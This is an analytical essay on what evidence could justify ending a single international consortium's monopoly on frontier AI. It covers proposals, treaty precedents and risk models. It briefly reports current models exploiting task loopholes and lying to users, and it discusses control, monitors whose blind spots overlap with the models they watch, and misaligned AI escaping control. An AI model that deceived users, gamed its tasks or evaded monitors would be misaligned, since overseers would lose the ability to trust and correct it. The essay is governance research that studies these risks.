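# What evidence could justify ending exclusive development of frontier AI

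## Exclusive AI development and the conditions proposed for ending it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, which can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. A small number of companies, mostly in the United States and China, compete to develop them. Some researchers would replace that competition with exclusivity, a legal arrangement under which only one body, an international consortium, may develop AI above a set level. In the version discussed here, the consortium's monopoly would last until researchers had solved alignment well enough to let others in. An AI system is aligned if it reliably pursues what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is watching it. Opening is the step that ends exclusivity by allowing other developers to work above the set level. An exit criterion is a stated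 condition that, once met, permits opening.

The argument for a monopoly on frontier AI development starts from how developers make these systems. An automated training process adjusts billions or trillions of numbers, and the model's behaviour results from those adjustments rather than from code that engineers write line by line. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) conclude in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that nobody can predict with any certainty how a model would act in situations that differ from its training. They point to current models that exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users despite their developers' best efforts. They think a much more capable model with the same faults could permanently disempower humanity.

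Competition makes the problem harder to fix. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, describes a race whose participants want, or say they want, to slow down and spend more on safety, but cannot because the others would overtake them. A sole developer would have no competitors to overtake it, so it could stop for a year to check something and lose nothing but time.

### The Multinational AGI Consortium

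The fullest proposal for such a monopoly is *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, has no agreed definition but usually refers to systems that can match or beat people at most economically valuable work. Under an international treaty, MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. It would be one highly secure facility, or possibly a small network of laboratories, and member states would share the benefits. The ban on development elsewhere would not cover narrow systems, such as those that read medical images or detect fraud.

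Hausenloy and colleagues argue that audits are not enough because a system may improve rapidly during training, so an inspector who arrives after the run has finished may be too late. Somebody therefore has to watch the run and be able to abort it. This is a good argument for close supervision but a weaker one for a single developer, since inspectors could sit in the data centres of several companies, as at least one later plan proposes.

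Hausenloy and colleagues would separate permitted from forbidden work by the computation used in a single training run, and suggest a limit of 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer). Signatory states would oblige cloud-computing providers to prevent larger runs in their territory, and would later have to track specialised chips as well. Computation is convenient to regulate because chips are physical objects and providers already measure their use. But a model's danger depends on its capability, and Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. On that trend, a capability that took 10²⁴ operations when the MAGIC paper appeared in October 2023 would take about one twenty-seventh of that three years later. A fixed limit would therefore allow more capable models each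 year, and outsiders could reach the forbidden level of capability without anyone having decided to end exclusive development. Hausenloy and colleagues would lower the threshold over time to compensate.

MAGIC would begin with models about as capable as existing ones, which in 2023 meant GPT-4, and make them "provably safe" before attempting anything stronger. If that worked, it would slowly expand their abilities, but if it could not prove them safe, it would stop building and wait for "new evidence and breakthroughs". Hausenloy and colleagues do not define what would count as proof, and they concede that substantial empirical evidence for safer designs is lacking.

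All of this governs the consortium's own growth. The proposal does not specify when anyone else may resume development. The closest it comes is a requirement to verify that a scientific result, such as a new medicine, poses no safety risk before members receive it. It also states that research could move from narrow systems to general ones if MAGIC's systems "are deemed to be sufficiently safe", but does not specify who would make that judgment.

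The historical comparisons may help explain the gap. Hausenloy and colleagues liken their moratorium to the phase-out of chlorofluorocarbons under the Montreal Protocol and, in a footnote, to the end of leaded petrol. Both phase-outs were meant to be permanent. If today's opaque models correspond to chlorofluorocarbons, the natural ending is a lasting ban on the method used to build them and a safe substitute that everyone may use. That would be a coherent way to open development, but it would also need a test of whether the substitute is safe, and the proposal contains none that an outsider could apply.

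Outsiders would have trouble applying any test for ending MAGIC's exclusivity. Its scientists would work in separate compartments and sign non-disclosure agreements backed by prison terms, and the consortium would vet its research before sharing it even with researchers from signatory countries. These restrictions have sound security reasons, but anyone judging a claim that alignment was solved would be reading evidence the claimant had already filtered.

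### Plans that do name an ending

Other proposals include at least a sentence or two on how the restrictions would end. The shortest is the Statement on Superintelligence, which tens of thousands of researchers, public figures and members of the public signed in late 2025. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) gives the full wording on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, the think tank behind the statement. The signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The prohibition would not be lifted before scientists broadly agreed that developers would build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supported going ahead.

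The words "not lifted before" make scientific consensus and public buy-in necessary but not sufficient for ending the ban, so a government could accept that both existed and still keep it without contradicting the statement. The statement does not specify whose agreement would count as a consensus. Public buy-in is a different kind of condition because it is not evidence about whether an AI system is aligned, though it may depend on such evidence. In a US poll that the institute released with the statement, 64% of respondents said superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable, which suggests that much of the public would look to scientists first.

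Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) offer the most developed proposal for a halt. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, the same figure as in MAGIC, and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. It would also restrict research into better algorithms. The 10²⁴ FLOP limit is severe by current standards. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, which are already behind the frontier, took roughly four and five times that much computation to train, respectively. Existing models would remain in use.

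The halt would last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, and Scher and colleagues expect that this could take decades. They then list, tentatively, what conditions for lifting it "may include":

- a strong field of alignment research, with a record over several years of solving alignment-related problems;
- an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work;
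- strong controls on misuse and proliferation;
- a globally monitored AI development project that proceeds with due caution.

World leaders might add requirements on unemployment or the concentration of power.

This is more than anyone else offers, and the first item is the most concrete, since a third party could examine a record of solved problems. During the halt, however, that record would have to come from systems no more capable than those that already exist. Scher and colleagues themselves expect far tougher alignment problems to appear only at advanced capability levels, where humanity could not recover from a failure. The decision would therefore depend on harder problems than those in the record. Years of success would still be some evidence, but someone would have to argue that the same methods would work on the harder problems.

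An earlier report, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), describes a similar global moratorium, lasting until the field has "justified confidence that progress can resume without catastrophic risk". This describes the goal well, but as a criterion it doesn't specify what would justify that confidence.

The most recent plan, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026), is a year-by-year scenario in which the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group, which also wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, calls this course of action Plan A and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. The plan involves no monopoly and calls for "multiple companies across multiple countries scaling slowly and safely", as quoted in Axios' *First look* (2026). The essayist Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text but is not a listed co-author, describes the plan's stages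 in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), which he says is his own opinion.

In Alexander's account, existing companies keep training models in the early 2030s, but in data centres that both governments can inspect and under a limit on capability. The two governments raise the limit together, at the same rate, and stop in the mid-2030s at systems about as capable as the most brilliant humans. Safety then depends mainly on control, which means keeping the AIs in secured facilities under constant watch so that even misaligned ones could not escape. Enormous numbers of these systems then work on the alignment problem. Once people are "very certain that AIs are fully aligned", perhaps around 2040, governments give the AIs the final say over matters such as the use of nuclear weapons, while humans continue to run ordinary policy.

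Plan A therefore requires evidence each time the ceiling rises, and much stronger evidence before the handover. The standard is higher still for superintelligence, where Alexander would accept the AIs' judgement and give them until 2100 if they need that long to be sure. Much of the proof would then come from the kind of system whose trustworthiness is in question, which Alexander calls a bootstrapping problem. The plan would address this by using the early systems under guard, first to make the AIs trustworthy enough for further alignment research. That order seems reasonable, but it depends heavily on the ability to recognise good alignment research when a possibly unreliable system produces it.

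Plan A also argues for hurrying, because arms-control agreements do not last. New START, the last US–Russian treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, broke down in 2023 and expired in 2026. Plan A estimates that about 1.5% of chips could escape detection, and that a hidden project using them might reach a decisive advantage after somewhat more than a decade. Meanwhile, chips and algorithms improve until dangerous training no longer needs a large data centre. If this argument is right, the agreement may collapse before a criterion that takes fifty years to satisfy can be met.

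### Monopolies, halts and the common question

Of these plans, only MAGIC is a monopoly. The Statement on Superintelligence and the agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted are halts that apply to every developer. Plan A is a regulated industry with a long pause in the middle. Under each plan, someone must show that developers can work above the old limit without producing a system that escapes human control. The evidence required depends little on who, if anyone, was working above that limit in the meantime.

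The available evidence would depend on whether frontier development is limited to a consortium or halted. A consortium could study its own frontier systems, including their failures, while a halt would leave researchers with weaker models and theory. But a consortium would have a stake in whether exclusive development ends, and it would control the data, which no single body would do under a halt.

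One arrangement can also follow the other. Scher and colleagues list a global project among the conditions for ending their halt, and that project would begin a monopoly if the rest of the world stayed under the limit. Finke assumes that it would, and notes that the project would still have to decide when to begin and end further restrictions, though in more favourable circumstances. Creating the project therefore postpones the exit decision and may improve the evidence for it.

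### What existing treaties offer

Finke's paper is one of the few works about how to end exclusive development. It assumes an agreement with a cap on training computation that the parties would raise in steps. A relaxation condition is a condition for raising the cap, and a termination condition is one for ending the agreement permanently.

Finke looked for models in the START treaty on strategic nuclear weapons, the Washington Naval Treaty, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, the two global treaties on nuclear weapons, the Paris Agreement and the ozone treaties. None of them contains criteria for ending the treaty once its goal is met. Their exit clauses mostly cover a state that wants to leave before then. START, for example, ran for fifteen years with a possible extension, and let a party withdraw over "extraordinary events" that endangered its supreme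 interests. The United States used a similar clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002.

The treaty record shows that diplomats have little practice in writing conditions for lifting a ban once its subject becomes safe, but it does not show that they cannot write them. Drafters of the ban on biological weapons had no such condition to write, because there is no foreseeable point at which those weapons become safe to own. Most proposed limits on AI, by contrast, are meant to end eventually.

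Finke then proposes four properties that a good condition should have. It should be accurate, tracking whether the risks have fallen even when companies try to satisfy only its wording and opponents of AI try to keep the restrictions in place. It should be verifiable, so that all parties can tell when it is met, though this tends to conflict with accuracy because research progress is hard to measure unambiguously. It should preserve sovereignty, since a state with no plausible way out is more likely to cheat. It should also have a successful precedent. Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent, on the assumption that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s.

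Finke grades seven types of condition. The table below puts the desiderata in order of weight and the most accurate types first.

| Type of condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| No condition at all | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| No incidents involving AI | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
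| A joint global AI project exists | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| A fixed expiry date | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal by one state after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| Criteria left for the parties to specify later | N/A | High | N/A | Medium |

Preparedness covers safety research and society's ability to absorb the effects of AI, from cyberattacks to job losses. The grades are one author's qualitative judgements, and a few are questionable. In the text, Finke rates the precedent for having no condition as low, but the table lists it as medium. The medium accuracy grade for incidents also looks generous, because Finke calls a quiet period under restrictions only weak evidence about what would happen without them, and notes that someone could stage incidents to keep the restrictions in place.

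In Finke's table, progress in preparedness is the only type of condition graded high for accuracy, and the only one that directly concerns whether anyone has made advanced AI safe. However, it has almost no precedent, and Finke calls how to determine it an open problem. Conditions that are easy to check, such as a calendar date or the existence of a joint project, reveal much less about whether the danger has passed.

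Finke therefore recommends that the parties specify the criteria later. The agreement would run for five years, and at the start the parties would set up an organisation to propose conditions for relaxing the limits on AI, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic social disruption. The parties would have to accept the proposal, which should guard against conditions that are too lax or too strict. A state could withdraw on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. The proposal is modelled on the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members committed themselves to research before cuts. Under Finke's agreement, however, the limits on AI would bind from the first day, and only the conditions for relaxing them would be settled later.

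Deferring the exit criteria has advantages, because nobody can yet write a good test of alignment for systems that do not exist, and several years under restrictions would show how safety research fares. But if the parties cannot agree on criteria after five years, they may agree to a two-year extension or terminate the agreement. A government that wanted to resume development could reject every proposed criterion and then refuse the extension. The restrictions would end because time had run out, a type of condition rated low for accuracy in Finke's table, without anyone having shown that alignment was closer. A consortium's exclusive right would face the same risk if its founders gave it a fixed term and left the exit criteria for later.

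The organisation would also need a starting point. Finke sketches several possible tests of preparedness but recommends none of them, and says that none would be sufficient by itself. Frontier AI companies already set conditions that a model must meet before release, and Finke urges them to develop these necessary conditions into sufficient ones.

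## What would have to be shown before development is opened

 *Taking control* (2023), a second paper that proposes MAGIC, would allow innovation once world leaders and AI experts have determined that it would be safe and beneficial. That one judgement, like the phrase "alignment is solved", runs together at least four claims:

1. This particular system is aligned.
2. The method behind it produces aligned systems up to some level of capability, C.
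3. Other developers, with less skill, less money or worse motives, will apply the method correctly.
4. A world with many such developers is safe.

A consortium that had built a well-behaved model would have evidence that the model is aligned. If it had built a long series of them in the same way, it would also have evidence about the method. But its success would be very little evidence of how other developers would do, because the monopoly would have kept them from trying. They would also have competitors, unlike the consortium.

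In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith counts the problem as solved once someone has built superintelligent agents and can safely use their main abilities, without humanity having lost control. On his account, this does not mean that anyone can safely build still more capable systems, or stay safe while keeping up with reckless competitors. One developer might succeed but hold too small a share of the world's power to stop a careless rival. Opening development would let back in the careless rivals that a working monopoly keeps out.

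### What evidence each claim needs

Evidence that one system is aligned covers only that system's trained weights. Researchers can test the system, monitor it in use and study its internal workings, but this doesn't show whether the same training method would produce another aligned system. To support a claim about the method, they would need to train many systems, vary their size and training data, and count every run, including discarded ones. The result would hold only up to C, and it is doubtful whether anyone can fix C in advance.

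The most direct evidence that other developers can use the method would come from outside teams applying it without the consortium's help. However, a team that volunteers for such a trial probably wants it to work. Developers after opening will have deadlines, and they will keep training their systems to do new things, which can undo the alignment. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that Li and colleagues found in 2025 that further training on examples of step-by-step reasoning could severely damage a model's safety. A useful trial would therefore include teams that skip steps or continue training afterwards.

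Only inspections and penalties will make an unwilling developer apply the method, and no trial can replace them. The consortium would therefore need evidence that inspectors could detect cheating.

Whether a world of many developers is safe depends on how many there are, whether they race each other, what their users want and how well societies can defend themselves. The number of developers is the easiest of these to reason about.

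### The arithmetic of many developers

Suppose that each developer has the same chance, p, of causing a catastrophe in any year, and that one developer's failure makes another's no more or less likely. A developer gets through a year safely with probability 1 − p. For N developers to get through T years, all NT developer-years have to go well, which has probability (1 − p)^(NT). The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore:

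1 − (1 − p)^(NT)

The table gives the chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years. If p, each developer's chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, is 0.1%, the ten-year chance is about 1% with one developer and about 18% with twenty. In 2023, Hausenloy and colleagues cited an estimate that perhaps 30 actors, and fewer than 100, could get enough computing power to train a state-of-the-art model.

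| Developers | p = 0.01% | p = 0.1% | p = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |
| 20 | 2% | 18% | 87% |
| 30 | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% | over 99% |

If a single developer carried a 1% risk, twenty developers would each have to be about twenty times safer to keep the total at 1%. How small p must be is a separate question.

Klotz and Sylvester (2014) applied the same formula to virus research in *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen*. They started from four undetected or unreported infections of laboratory staff in 2,044 laboratory-years, a rate of about 0.2% a year per laboratory. For ten laboratories working for ten years, that gives an 18% chance of at least one escape. A US government assessment of one planned facility implied a yearly risk of 2.4%, which would raise that chance to 91%.

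An escape does not always cause a pandemic. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* (Cohen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) cites a later estimate by Klotz that puts the risk of a release from 14 laboratories over five years at 15.8%, but the risk of a pandemic at only about 2.5%. Anyone using the formula for AI would likewise have to specify whether p refers to a system escaping its developer's control or to the catastrophe that might follow.

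The bigger difficulty is estimating p at all. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of experiments that make viruses more dangerous, reports very different estimates of the chance that a laboratory starts a pandemic. Lipsitch and Inglesby put it at between 0.01% and 0.1% a year. Fouchier used the same data, allowed for the special precautions in his own influenza research, and estimated one pandemic every 33 billion years. Biologists have records of past escapes, but nobody has a comparable record for AI systems capable of permanently escaping human control, so every value of p in the table is an assumption.

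### When failures are not independent

After opening, many developers would probably use the consortium's method, so their failures would be linked. This could move the total in either direction.

The total risk is lower if developers' failures are linked and each developer's average risk stays the same. If all twenty developers fail together or not at all, the total is 1%, the same as for one developer. A milder case is a 1 in 11 chance that the method has a hidden flaw that makes p 1%, with p otherwise 0.01%, so that the average is still 0.1%. The total risk for twenty developers is then 87% if the flaw exists and 2% if it does not, which averages just under 10% instead of 18%.

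About four-fifths of the risk in that lower figure comes from the possibility that the shared method has a hidden flaw. Every developer would then have the same flaw, and nobody would be well placed to help contain the damage. Looking for flaws in the shared method would therefore be more useful than checking whether each developer is careful.

Shared methods raise the total when safety depends on one AI catching another's failures. Suppose a developer's system seriously misbehaves in one year out of ten, and a monitoring system from another company misses one such case in a hundred. Then p is 0.1%. If the two systems share blind spots, the monitor might miss one case in ten instead. That would raise p to 1%, and the total for twenty developers could rise from 18% to as much as 87%.

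Current models make many of the same mistakes. In one dataset analysed in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) includes work by Nogueira and colleagues on programs written by twelve models. Combining five programs by majority vote improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently.

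These are errors in programming and prediction, and alignment failures may behave differently. But they give good reason to doubt any safety argument that relies on one company's model to check another's. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) also warns that counting providers may overstate how diverse a group of models is.

The formula also keeps p fixed as developers are added, but competition may raise it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models companies that compete for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of catastrophe. Each company gains from arriving early but bears only part of the danger that its speed adds. In the main version of the model, the number of companies does not affect total danger at a given speed, so extra companies add risk only by making everyone race faster. The risk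 is still 53% with two companies, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. A shared rule on speed cuts the three-company figure to 6%.

These percentages are illustrative, since Gan took the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and fitted the model to it. The finding that companies race harder when there are more of them also depends on the model's assumptions. If each company instead adds a fixed amount of danger, adding companies can make each one slow down, though total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates. Still, the gap between 75% and 6% suggests that a case for opening development should specify the rules under which the new developers would compete.

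### The alignment tax

The alignment tax, or safety tax, is the extra money, computation or time that an aligned system needs, or the performance it loses, compared with an equivalent unaligned one. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) credits the idea to Christiano.

Researchers often measure the alignment tax as a fall in test scores after alignment training, and the results vary a lot. In one experiment in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025), stronger alignment lowered the score on school mathematics problems from 82.2 to 65.5 for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, but only from 57.0 to 54.7 for Llama3.1-8B, a model of similar size. Both models' scores on a test of truthfulness rose.

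The tax may be avoidable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes methods that reduce the loss to a slight one. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), also a survey, finds that the evidence supports measuring safety and usefulness together rather than assuming that improving one must reduce the other. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) defines the tax as zero if reasoning performance does not fall, and proposes a training method intended to achieve that.

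A method that the consortium trusts could have far greater drawbacks than losing a few points on a test. It might require months of checks before each training run, or a less capable design. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that safer designs are at a disadvantage and that a competitive market favours unsafe systems. Their footnote adds that none of the safer designs they mention could compete with today's opaque models given more computation.

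If a safety method adds expense or reduces capability, the consortium could accept that without losing customers, because it has no competitors. After opening, a company that used the method would be at a disadvantage against one that didn't. Developers might therefore not use it fully, even if it worked perfectly and were free to all. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) makes the same point about current safety techniques, which developers are more likely to adopt if they are simple to implement and reduce capability only slightly.

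The safety tax, meaning the extra computation, time and lost performance that safety requires, does not have to be zero. Carlsmith thinks it only has to be low enough to avoid a loss of control given the competitors that actually exist, even if the most reckless developer imaginable could still go faster. Regulation can help by requiring every developer to take safety measures, although anyone who cheats would still gain an advantage. The consortium should therefore publish the size of its method's safety tax alongside the evidence that the method works. Otherwise outsiders cannot judge whether other developers would use it.

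A race between companies may cancel part of the benefit of more productive safety research. In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive lowers the risk from 75% to 63% if the companies keep their original speed. But they respond by racing faster, which raises the risk to 66%.

### Misuse of aligned systems

An aligned system does what its developers and users intend, and some of them will intend harm. Carlsmith gives the example of a doomsday cult that builds an AI to destroy the world. That AI has not gone rogue, because it is doing what its makers wanted.

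Alignment offers some protection against hostile users, because a responsible developer can train its system to refuse dangerous requests, but it offers none against a developer who wants to cause harm or doesn't care who the customers are. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) warn that alignment efforts can even increase large-scale risks, and advise governments to support alignment work that specifically reduces accidents or misuse.

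Scher and colleagues expect some AI-enabled weapons, possibly including biological ones, to be cheap to use and extremely hard to defend against. Even if defenders can eventually protect critical computer systems, attackers may have capable AI before that work is finished. A case for opening development would therefore need evidence about access controls, the strength of each developer's safeguards and the state of society's defences. The consortium's aligned systems could help build those defences before development is opened, but aligning the systems would not show that the defences were ready.

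Opening development would increase the number of developers who decide whom to serve. The risk of misuse is therefore a reason to delay opening, even though the monopoly was created to solve alignment and misuse is also a matter for criminal law and export controls. But keeping the consortium in place avoids some misuse risks while creating others, because the people who run a monopoly can misuse it too. Scher and colleagues warn that an aligned superintelligence could give whoever controls it unrivalled economic, military or technological power.

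### Whether the consortium should be exempt

If a system is too dangerous for other developers to build, it may also be too dangerous for the consortium. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody, including an international standards body, knows how to align advanced AI. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) makes a similar point about a possible US government project, arguing that powerful, uncontrolled AI could pose extreme risks wherever it is built.

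Having fewer developers helps a great deal if each has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe per year, but at 10% a year even a single developer has a 65% chance of causing one within ten years.

The consortium's p could be lower than anyone else's, because it would not be racing competitors. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that a central project let both technical staff and leaders call an emergency pause, and that a board with binding authority approve the training of new models. The project would have to make a positive case for safety before each new stage, and its leaders would have to be willing to abandon the goal of building AGI quickly.

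This answer works only if the consortium stops when it cannot show that the next step is safe. If it continues anyway, the objection is correct and the exemption should end. The consortium therefore needs good evidence about its current system and its method before each expansion of its own work, long before it considers opening development. When it does consider opening, the main dispute should be about what other developers would do.

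## How strong the evidence must be

No evidence about alignment will be perfect, so governments deciding whether to end the consortium's monopoly can make two mistakes. They can let other developers in before alignment is good enough, or keep them out after it is. A stricter exit criterion makes the first mistake less likely but the second more likely, and only better evidence makes both less likely. How much proof governments should demand therefore depends on how bad each mistake would be.

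### A threshold for a single decision

Suppose first that governments must decide once and for all. Let B be the gain if they open development and nothing goes wrong, and H the loss if opening causes a catastrophe, both compared with keeping the monopoly. If q is the probability that opening causes a catastrophe, the expected result of opening is:

(1 − q)B − qH

This is positive, and opening is worthwhile, when:

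q < B/(B + H)

If the catastrophe would be 100 times as bad as opening would be good, q must be below 1/101, or about 1%, so governments would have to be about 99% sure that the catastrophe would not happen. If it would be 1,000 times as bad, q must be below about 0.1%, and they would have to be about 99.9% sure.

These limits cover all developers together, so a 1% limit split evenly among twenty developers over ten years would leave each about 0.005% a year.

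### The risk that opening adds

The monopoly has dangers of its own, so q has to be the risk that opening adds, not the total risk in a world with many developers. If r is the probability of catastrophe under continued exclusivity, the condition becomes:

q < (1 − r) × B/(B + H)

Suppose H/B = 100 and the monopoly carries a 5% risk. Opening is worthwhile if it adds less than 0.94 percentage points to that risk. A total risk of 5.5% after opening would therefore be acceptable, even though it is far above 1%. If opening lowered the total to 4%, it would be the safer choice even with no other benefit.

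*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) lists ways a pause in AI development could backfire, and several that would also apply to a monopoly might account for its 5%. States might run covert programmes. Enforcement might need a control apparatus strong enough to push the world towards totalitarianism. Work might move to the military, with less oversight and a greater risk of an AI-assisted coup. A temporary measure might become permanent. The list also includes a risk that would make the eventual opening more dangerous: chips and algorithms may keep improving during the restrictions, so that lifting them sets off a sudden jump in capability.

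Delay can also leave people exposed for longer to threats that advanced AI could reduce, such as engineered diseases. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) argues that delaying superintelligence tends to lower total existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent loss) if AI is dangerous relative to all other threats combined, and to raise it otherwise. Longer exposure to other threats is a weaker objection to a monopoly than to a halt, because the consortium could still build the systems that reduce them.

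The same goes for lives that AI might save. Bostrom points out that 170,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases that superintelligence might cure. If the consortium develops and shares the cures, the gain from opening includes only what other developers would add. If they would add only a tenth as much as under a consortium that shares nothing, H/B rises from 100 to 1,000 and the threshold falls from 1% to 0.1%. Governments should therefore demand stronger evidence before ending a monopoly that shares its benefits than before ending one that doesn't. They would also need their own estimate of the benefits, since the consortium and its potential competitors both have reasons to misstate them.

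### The value of waiting

Governments could keep the monopoly for another year, learn more and decide again. They might not be able to restore it after ending it, because nobody can recall every copy of a published model or make engineers forget how they trained it. In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed this kind of asymmetry for projects that permanently destroy a natural environment. They showed that being able to decide later with better information has a value of its own, now usually called option value. It counts against the irreversible step even for someone who is not averse to risk.

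In a two-period example, H/B is 100, and the consortium's method is either sound or has a flaw that would cause a catastrophe after opening. Governments can open now or wait a year for a test. The test gives a warning for 90% of flawed methods (its sensitivity) and clears 80% of sound ones (its specificity). Waiting forfeits 5% of B.

If the probability of a flaw is 5%, opening now is too risky. In 1,000 such cases, 50 methods would be flawed, and the test would clear 5 of them along with 760 of the 950 sound ones. The risk after a clean result is therefore 5 in 765, or 0.65%, which is low enough to open. The risk after a warning is 45 in 235, or 19%, so the monopoly should continue.

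Waiting for the test can be worthwhile even when the risk is below the one-shot threshold. At a risk of 0.5%, the test would catch 4.5 flawed methods in 1,000 cases and avoid losses of 450B. It would also wrongly block 199 sound methods and delay another 796, at a total cost of about 239B. Governments should therefore wait at this level of risk, even though the one-shot rule would allow them to open.

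In general, with sensitivity s, specificity t and a year's delay costing a share d of B, waiting is better than opening now when:

q/(1 − q) > [1 − t(1 − d)]B/(sH)

It is better than keeping the monopoly regardless of the result when:

q/(1 − q) < t(1 − d)B/[(1 − s)H]

The table applies these conditions to four cases, all with a specificity of 80%.

| H/B | Sensitivity | Cost of a year's delay | Open now if risk is below | Keep the monopoly if risk is above |
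|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 5% of B | 0.27% | 7.1% |
| 100 | 90% | 20% of B | 0.40% | 6.0% |
| 100 | 50% | 5% of B | 0.48% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 5% of B | 0.027% | 0.75% |

Between the two limits, the test is worth a year's delay. Above the upper limit, even a clean result would leave too much risk, so governments should keep the monopoly and look for a better test. Lowering the test's sensitivity to 50% narrows the range between the limits far more than quadrupling the harm from delay does.

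Another test is worth waiting for only if its result could change the decision. In the example, one clean result lowers the risk from 5% to 0.65%, so a second test is worth another year. A second clean result lowers the risk to 0.08%. Even if a third test then gave a warning, the risk would be only 0.37%, which is below the one-shot threshold, so governments should end exclusive development without running it. But the second test justifies the extra year only if it can catch flaws that the first one missed.

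Research may also reduce the danger while governments wait. Bostrom cites a rule from a 2021 model by Binder that the best time to act is when the proportional yearly improvement in safety equals the yearly background risk. To apply this to opening, suppose the risk starts at 5% and falls by a tenth each year, while the monopoly carries a 0.1% risk of catastrophe a year. Waiting reduces the total risk for about fifteen years, until the risk from opening is about 1% and another year would remove no more danger than it adds. If the monopoly's own risk were 0.5% a year, waiting would achieve almost nothing.

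### What economic models find

Published models give very different limits on acceptable risk, mostly because they assign different values to the gains and losses. Bostrom's simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes people have 40 years left on average, and successful superintelligence would raise this to 1,400 by keeping everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching then increases life expectancy if the chance of killing everyone is below 97%. This is the one-shot rule with B equal to 1,360 years of life and H equal to 40. If AI added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

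*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) also asks whether to adopt AI at all, but includes consumption. In its main model, AI raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year, or makes consumption infinite at once, but adopting it carries a single immediate risk of extinction. AI may also halve the death rate, which would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the highest extinction risk worth taking. Gamma measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

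| Gamma | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

When gamma is 2 or more, the value of a year of life has a ceiling, however much a person consumes, so even infinite wealth justifies little risk. Longer lives justify much more risk, because a person loses the same thing by dying of cancer as by dying in a catastrophe. For a medical optimist, the case for accepting AI's risks therefore depends mainly on whether AI would extend lives, and the case for opening development depends on whether outside developers would extend them further than the consortium could.

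Both calculations are all or nothing, and allowing for delay changes the results. In Bostrom's timing model, the risk starts at a given level and falls by a fixed percentage each year. If it starts at 50%, the best delay is 9.4 years when the risk falls by 10% a year, and 3.9 years when it falls by half each year. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, immediate launch is best because waiting reduces it too little. But if future years of life are discounted by 3% a year, the best delay in that 1% case becomes 29 years.

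Bostrom also expects safety research to speed up once a very capable system exists, because researchers can study the system itself under constraints and use it to help them. He therefore favours building such a system quickly and then pausing, often for months or a few years, before full deployment. A consortium could do this research before anyone else was allowed to develop frontier AI. His argument for a brief pause would then support a period of exclusivity, though probably a much shorter one than most supporters of a monopoly have in mind.

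When Bostrom adds safety tests, the launch date depends on the results, with governments launching early after good ones and late after bad ones. In his eight scenarios, the tests sometimes lengthen the average wait and sometimes shorten it. The average risk at launch still ranges from 4% to 21% across the scenarios. The tests are crude, since a system with a 10% risk passes nine times in ten and one with a 20% risk passes eight times in ten. They could help rule out a very dangerous system, but they would do little to show that the risk is below 1%.

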